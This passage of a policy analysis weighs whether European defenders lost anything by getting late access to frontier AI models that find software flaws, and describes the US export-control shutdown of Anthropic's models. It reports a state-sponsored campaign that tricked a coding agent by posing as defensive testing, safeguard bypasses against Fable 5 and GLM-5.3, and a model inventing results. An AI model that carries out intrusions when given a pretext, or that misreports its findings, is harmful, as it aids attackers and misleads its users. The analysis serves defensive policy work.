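4. Nobody else's repairs would have protected the defender anyway.

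If all four are true, early access gives the defender a useful head start, and losing a few weeks of it does harm. If any one is false, waiting does little harm, for example because the model finds only trivial bugs or because attackers are years behind. A defender who cannot fix bugs gains little from finding more of them. One whose suppliers fix everything needs to install updates quickly, which doesn't require a frontier model.

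### Whether the flaws matter

The best-documented case is the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

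A severity rating describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit it. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic criminals do well enough with flaws that are years old, and he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days by mid-September. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly note that the AI-assisted campaigns known so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. An organisation can find these problems without Mythos.

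In at least one case, an AI system found a flaw that attackers were about to use. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it. This is Google's account of its own product, but it is the kind of event that would support the argument for a head start.

The evidence from October 2026 is less clear. So many critical vulnerabilities came out in a short time, including ones in GitLab and one called PHP2Shell, that people began to speak of "Black October". These disclosures alone don't show that break-ins increased. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on incident responders looks like a sign that the system was working, since more people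 were finding and patching flaws.

So the first premise holds best for organisations that a foreign intelligence service would use a zero-day against, such as ministries, armed forces and central banks. It is weaker for a furniture retailer, at least while criminals still have enough old flaws to exploit. But Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes able to carry out an entire attack.

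### When attackers catch up

Some attackers do not have to catch up, because they can misuse the defender's own tool. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a framework around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data, while humans stepped in at a few decision points. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government and breached a small number of them.

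The campaign relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and the model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. But they used a product that anyone could buy. If a model is on general sale, a defender's head start over attackers lasts only until someone gets past the safeguards. To get the capabilities of a restricted model such as Mythos, an attacker would have to compromise an approved customer or wait for a similar model from another developer.

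The obvious alternative to early access is to wait for an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets in turning each into an attack. The steps run from reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

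The second task was "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the takeover in one of its ten attempts, which was well above its usual performance.

The testers ran the American models with their safeguards off. An attacker who buys the public version of one of those models gets less capability than these scores suggest, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison is still about right for measuring a head start, because defenders in trusted-access programmes get models with fewer restrictions. A more serious limitation is that Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

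These results show a large gap. To express such a gap in time, testers find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

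Other estimates fall in or near the same range:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.
- Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives Epoch AI's October estimate. It places GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

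It is unclear whether open-weight models catch up faster on cyber tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months overall, which is shorter than its figure for cyber tasks. CAISI found a shorter lag on cyber tasks for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February 2026 on cyber abilities and one from December 2025 overall.

A disagreement about GLM-5.3 also matters a good deal for Europe. Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks and announced in mid-August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safety controls. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that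 Glasswing had given defenders a head start over attackers with similarly capable models, and that such models "have now arrived". Using simple techniques that failed against Claude, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts.

Epoch AI's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3, released in August, is roughly level with the best models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. Tests by the security firm Irregular also suggest that GLM-5.3 was still some way behind. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic may be right that GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit unaided, as Mythos Preview can, while Epoch AI is right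 that it does so less well. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a Chinese rival.

AISI made a more direct comparison on 8 December, when *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released the Kimi weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Open-weight models have thus repeated, on schedule, the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring, although AISI had warned in July that its figures could not predict whether they would.

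Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting access was already pointless because freely available models had closed the gap. The Kimi K3 results showed a month later that this was premature. But it was a fair forecast for any single model, since the restriction on Mythos 5 gave defenders with access a head start of about five months. The head start begins again with each new frontier model, and a defender who always gets the model five months late gets it at about the same time as the attackers.

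### What a defender can repair in the time

Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month are close to the best anyone could expect. Mozilla owns the code, employs people who know it and sends users updates every week. It also had practice, and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement both to more capable models and to Mozilla engineers' better techniques for steering them and filtering out noise.

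A bank or a ministry has to take more steps to fix a flaw. For software it has bought, it has to wait for the maker's patch, test the patch with its other programs, schedule an outage and then install the patch on every machine. For its own software, it has to write the patch itself before testing and installing it.

Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) reports that attackers are getting quicker, citing ENISA's latest report, from November. Patches are one reason, because a patch changes the lines of code that contained the mistake. An attacker who compares the old and new versions can work out what the mistake was and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Security people call such a flaw an N-day, because a known number of days have passed since it became public.

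Working out an exploit from a patch used to take an expert a lot of time. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox security patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave a low-privilege user full control of the machine.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, which any attacker can download. They studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published in Firefox's open code and when it reaches users' computers. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker if the visitor simply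 loaded the page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 excludes more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on preliminary tests and on building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The result is still a concern for anyone who updates slowly, because weekly releases, which are fast by industry standards, were too slow here.

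When a few software makers get a frontier model early, they publish many more patches, and attackers can learn from each patch about a flaw that perhaps nobody had known. Users who install the patches within days are safer than before, but a hospital that installs them every three months may be less safe, because attackers have many more hints about flaws it hasn't fixed yet. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update, but anyone can read the changed code of an open-source program.

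### Whose patches protect whom

Hundreds of millions of people received the fixes that came out of Mozilla's work with Opus 4.6, and none of them needed access to the model. With Windows, Linux and other shared software too, users' protection depends on whether the maker has the model and how fast they install the fixes, and hardly at all on their nationality.

A national system, such as a population register or a court's case-management system, may exist in only one country, sometimes in only one copy. If the state or its contractor does not look for flaws in it, attackers may be the first to do so.

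Industrial equipment falls in between. The maker of a controller for water pumps can find a flaw and write one patch for all its customers, so the maker's access matters. But each waterworks has to install the patch, perhaps during a shutdown that happens once or twice a year. Each has also connected the controllers to other machines in its own way, and the maker cannot see mistakes in those connections.

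The point about connections applies to offices too. Every organisation chooses its own passwords, permissions and network rules, even if all its software is standard, so it always has settings of its own to check. For example, no software company could have sent out a patch for the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy test.

Owners of bespoke systems have an advantage over attackers because they have the source code and outsiders usually don't. They also don't publish patches for attackers to study. The Windows experiment suggests that this secrecy will protect them less as models get better at reading compiled programs, although the model in that experiment had a patch to show it where to look. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on compiled code but expect the threat to grow.

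### A worked example

The premises about attackers and about repair both concern time, so simple arithmetic can combine them. Let day 0 be 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A user gets access on day *A* and needs *R* days to find and repair its flaws. Attackers get an equally good tool on day *L*. The user finishes on day *A* + *R*, so the number of days on which its flaws are open to equally equipped attackers is

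exposure = *A* + *R* − *L*, or zero if the result is negative.

ENISA had access by 10 September, which is day 156. If attackers reach parity after 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, they do so on day 198, or 22 October. A user admitted on the same day as ENISA therefore has 42 days to make repairs before then. If the repairs take 60 days, the user finishes on day 216 and is exposed for 18 days.

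The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The lag that Epoch AI measured for GLM-5.3 also holds for Mythos Preview, and all attackers reach parity on the same day.
- Nobody exploits the flaws before that day, and from then on attackers could find any of them.
- The user starts scanning on the day it gets access, with its staff, contract and isolated machines ready.
- Sixty days (an illustrative figure) cover everything from the first scan to the last installed patch, and every flaw stays open until the end.
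- Nobody else finds or fixes any of the flaws, and the user got no help from other models or from partners' findings before day 156.

ENISA has few systems of its own to repair, so the user in the example is better thought of as a ministry that got access on the same date.

The lag makes the most difference. At the short end, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on general abilities, not specifically on cyber tasks. At the long end, *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would increase a lag of 198 days to as many as 396. The table shows, for three repair times, the exposure of a user admitted on day 156.

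| Day attackers reach parity | Basis | 30-day repair | 60-day repair | 120-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Raschka's general lag | 93 days | 123 days | 183 days |
| 122 | Low end of AISI's July range (4 months) | 64 | 94 | 154 |
| 143 | GLM-5.3 counted as equal to Mythos Preview, weights out on about 28 August | 43 | 73 | 133 |
| 173 | Lyptus Research (5.7 months) | 13 | 43 | 103 |
| 198 | Middle of Epoch AI's range | 0 | 18 | 78 |
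| 396 | Twice Epoch AI's figure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, attackers reach parity before the user has the model, so the user gets no head start. If Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 is accurate, ENISA's access came about two weeks too late to give it a head start.

The evidence suggests that parity with Mythos Preview came fairly near day 198. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October (days 177 to 207), matched the later Mythos 5, so parity probably came by then and may have come earlier. A lag of 396 days looks much too long, because even on simulated networks it built itself, AISI found no lag above seven months for the 2026 models.

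The result is similar for Mythos 5, the model ENISA actually received. ENISA had it for about eight weeks before anyone could download the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, so a 60-day repair would have finished slightly too late. The lead was shorter still if measured to October, when Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Earlier access reduces exposure only if the repair would otherwise finish after parity. With parity on day 198 and a 60-day repair, anyone who gets the model by day 138 (23 August) finishes in time, and each day of delay after that adds a day of exposure. One of Glasswing's original partners, starting on day 0, finishes on day 60, and a partner that joined on 2 June finishes on day 116. Neither has any exposure, so on this measure the original partner gains nothing from its extra eight weeks. Some of the European complaints about not being first were therefore about weeks that would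 have made no difference to a quick repairer. Those weeks would have mattered to a slow one, since a 180-day repair has to begin by day 18.

Assuming that every flaw stays open until the last day is pessimistic. If the user repairs its flaws at an even rate over 60 days, it will have closed 70% of them by day 198. The other 30% will remain open for another nine days on average. The user could reduce the risk further by repairing the most dangerous flaws first, which requires no one's permission.

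Shared code shortens the user's repair work because the makers of its standard software fix some of the flaws. Suppose the user has 100 flaws and the makers have already found and fixed half of them. If repair time is proportional to the number of flaws, the other 50 take 30 days, and the user finishes 12 days before parity. The break-even point is 30% shared code, at which the work takes 42 days and ends at parity. At 80%, the work takes 12 days. But if the user spends most of the original 60 days waiting for a planned shutdown, shared code reduces the number of exposed flaws but does not shorten the 18 days of exposure. This assumes that the user has installed the makers' patches. If it hasn't, it is also exposed to N-day attacks on the shared code.

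### What attack and defence cost

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what it costs to create and manage organisational capability, and those costs fall unevenly on different actors. A new tool can therefore favour the attacker in one contest and the defender in another, depending on who they are. Slayton considers it too simple to say that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace because they need only one way in while defenders must guard everything.

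Her account fits the evidence from 2026 well. Searching for flaws has become cheap for both attackers and defenders. According to AISI, a full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. After the search, an attacker needs only one exploit that works and loses little if nine others fail, while a defender has to complete every repair. A model can help with repairs, but much of their cost comes from staff, procedures and outages. Mozilla had already covered most of those costs before it got access to Mythos Preview.

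*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) looks at the opposite case, "trailing-edge organisations", which have little money and old systems. They face attackers whom AI has made more capable, but cannot adopt AI defences themselves. A small hospital might be an example. If Anthropic gave it Mythos 5 tomorrow, somebody there would still have to set up an isolated machine, read the findings and replace a database whose maker has gone out of business. In the terms of the worked example, the hospital's *R* is very large, so an earlier *A* would help it very little.

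Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea to countries, arguing that a state whose defenders lack frontier models while its adversaries use them is itself on the trailing edge. This is partly right. Such a state cannot scan its own tax software with the best tool, but it still receives Microsoft's and Mozilla's patches on the same day as everyone else. A state with excellent access may also have hundreds of trailing-edge hospitals and town councils. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, has said that AI will at first expose organisations that neglected the basics, and AISI's early access to each new model does not prevent that.

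### Who most needs to be early

Makers of widely used software and equipment come first, because each fix they release protects all their customers. If Glasswing left out a European maker, that maker's customers everywhere lost time, including those in the United States. The benefit depends on customers updating quickly, since a published patch helps attackers target those who have not installed it.

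Early access matters almost as much to operators of systems that nobody else will scan, if a capable adversary would want to get in, repairs take months, and the operators have staff who can make the repairs. Defence ministries, power grid operators and banks, for their central systems, often meet these conditions. They cannot make up for a late start by working faster, because much of their repair time goes to tests and planned shutdowns.

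An ordinary company that runs standard software and updates it promptly gains little from getting the model early. It does need to check its own network settings, but a public model with safeguards can help with that. Under-resourced organisations are at greater risk but have even less use for early access. They would benefit more from someone who installs patches for them, replaces their oldest machines or sells them a product that already uses a frontier model for scanning.

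ENISA fits none of these groups, and its late access delayed few of its own repairs. The delay may have harmed the quality of its warnings, because until September it had to tell 27 governments how urgently to patch without having tried Mythos itself. AISI's published tests gave ENISA some of the missing information, but they could not show how the model would perform on the systems that European governments run.

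## Washington's power to grant and withdraw access

Calculations of a defender's head start assume that the defender can keep the model until repairs are finished. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreigners, and the company could not tell which users were foreign. The department dropped the restriction 18 days later, and no court ever ruled on whether it had been lawful.

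### The law behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the export of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations. A company that needs a licence may not export until BIS grants one.

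Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export regulations treat some dealings inside the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" on American soil, the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. ENISA, the BSI and Britain's NCSC are all foreign persons, as is a German programmer working in New York on a temporary visa.

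BIS normally makes a new restriction by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately and binds only that company, and competitors may not know that the letter exists. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment, to control sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Public restrictions have often followed.

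Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, relying on two powers described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulations allow BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

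Washington once planned to control AI exports through a published rule. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework on "AI diffusion" that sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could export advanced AI chips to the top tier with few limits, to the middle tier in capped quantities, and to the bottom tier, which included China and Russia, almost not at all. The top tier included the United Kingdom and ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Most other members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle tier, so the framework would have divided the EU's single market.

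The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, saying it would have held back American innovation. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the administration promised a replacement. Because of the rescission, Commerce had no published category for model weights when it wanted to restrict a model a year later, so it used a letter instead. The letter had no tiers, so a German ministry was in the same position as a Russian one.

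### Whether using a model counts as an export

When someone in Madrid uses Fable 5, the weights stay where they are and only text is sent back and forth. The Commerce Department had never before treated this as an export, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a foreigner who uses software over the internet does not receive an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. Its members evidently thought that existing law did not cover such use.

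Mayer Brown also points to the definition of "technology", which covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify any such item in the letter.

The government could answer that using a model is a way of extracting it. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument with the export rules for software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, can be a deemed export. Giving the same person the object code, which computers run, is not, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source from it with enough work. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model an export.

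The government has a stronger argument based on what the model writes. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the order's legal basis at least plausible. An answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to use, say, a cyberattack tool that the regulations already cover. But most of Fable 5's answers contain no such information, so Commerce could justify blocking all of them only by showing that Anthropic's filters would fail to stop the dangerous ones. On this theory, the order's legality depends on how good the safeguards were, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

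Washington would have a much clearer right to forbid the transfer of a model's weights than to forbid remote use, because the weights are the technology itself. This matters to Europeans who would like an American developer to install its model in a data centre they control. Once transferred, however, the weights would be much harder to take back than remote access.

Legion LegalTech, whose staff in Canada had been using Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send another letter on the same theory. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and a court would take far longer to rule, so the theory's weakness would be little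 help to a European customer in the short run.

### The shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

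Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass.

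The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the company disabled both models within hours. Its older models stayed available. Going by Anthropic's statement, these included Mythos Preview, so a European member of Glasswing lost its best tool but kept a very good one. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few organisations can have come to rely on it. The direct damage to European defence was therefore probably small, but the same letter could do much more damage a year into a contract.

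Commerce did not publish or explain the letter, but Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies within days. *Lawmakers demand answers* (Duncan, 2026) reports that on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked why the department had acted and whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments therefore had no formal opportunity to point out how the order would affect allied governments.

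### Which model came back, and to whom

Reports of the models' return differ, partly because Anthropic restored them in stages. The company's own announcement and the lawyers' reading of the letters give this order of events:

| Date in June and July | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No users | No users |
| 26 June | No users | Approved US organisations |
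| 30 June | Commerce lifts the licence requirement | Commerce lifts the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. An annex listed them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A German engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a power company in Germany. Commerce could clear organisations by naming them in the annex,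 so it could have included allied cyber agencies if it had wanted to.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Anthropic and Mayer Brown both put it on 26 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced in a short update of 1 July that access to both models was restored, but explained in the main text that it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other domestic and international partners in Glasswing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes the same limit.

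After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to foreign partners, including European agencies, but it still consulted Washington before doing so. This makes it more likely that the US government's wishes contributed to ENISA's wait until September, though it does not show that any official objected to ENISA.

### European reactions

The shutdown came just before President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 summit at Evian. Over lunch, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked the leaders for a US-led coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, including rules on access. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the governments also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models.

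Later in June Macron's government dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an alliance around AI supply chains. France had received informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy US export controls on chips, which might have restricted sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. He mainly asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal promise.

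Other Europeans focused on how little say they had. Five days after the letter, CEPS compared ENISA's weeks of petitioning Anthropic to waiting in a queue, and noted that the United States had just shown it could close the queue overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the episode as proof that allied access is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. They add that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Specialists were less pessimistic about the relationship itself. More than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, and the German Marshall Fund reports that trust between the two sides' cyber communities held up, thanks to years of joint operations.

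Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He argues that the administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that if it wanted to coerce its allies, it would be unlikely to start by making its most profitable companies shut off their services. The evidence supports his view of the motive. Kim (2026) reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that the letter's stated concern was use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Americans also lost access to the models.

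But a defender who loses a tool by accident still can't use it. A future order may also disrupt Americans less. HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. If Anthropic learns to identify foreign users this way, it can obey a future order by cutting off only them. American customers would then have much less reason to complain, and their complaints are one of the main things that would discourage Washington from issuing such an order.

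### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it early.

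Under the order's wording, the government's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries, including HSF Kramer's, instead describe a review before public release. A developer that follows the framework exactly would let American agencies use a model for up to 30 days before any bank, software maker or foreign agency gets it. That is a fifth of the lead that Mythos 5 had over the best open-weight model, and losing that time would most affect organisations that are slow to make repairs.

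The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which government and industry coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm the flaws and distribute patches. Its provisions on wider access to models name American users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It gives allied governments no role in selecting partners or in the clearinghouse. Europeans would still receive patches for shared software, but American officials would know about the flaws sooner.

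After Anthropic, OpenAI was the next developer affected by the new arrangement. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default but cooperated because it saw this as the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release.

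When its models returned, Anthropic voluntarily promised to give designated US agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both. It also volunteered to show the government its threat reports before publication and to take part in the clearinghouse. European agencies that depend on these reports will presumably read them later than American ones.

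On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as companies policing themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

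None of these reported terms gives Washington a say over foreign customers or protects those customers from losing access. The government influences who gets a model abroad in other ways. It helps choose early partners under the June order, and it can send another letter at any time. Since October, it has also joined Anthropic in reviewing every application for the company's highest tier of cyber access.

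### What Washington has kept secret

The full June order is public, including the 30-day period and the list of responsible agencies, but the tests and scores that make a model "covered" are classified. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it. The government has not published the evidence behind the June directive either, so outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's account and remarks by Sacks.

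This secrecy has some justification. If a test of hacking ability were published, developers could more easily train models to do badly on it, and adversaries would learn which skills the NSA worries about. The case for keeping the rules for choosing partners secret, or for not letting a European agency know whether it is eligible, seems weaker.

### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration says developers take part by choice. The June order expressly rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, and they lasted less than two weeks.

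Critics from different political camps reply that a company cannot freely refuse a government that has just shut down its competitor. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that together they do, because the administration now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and approves the timing of releases. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market R Street Institute calls the June directive the same preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS.

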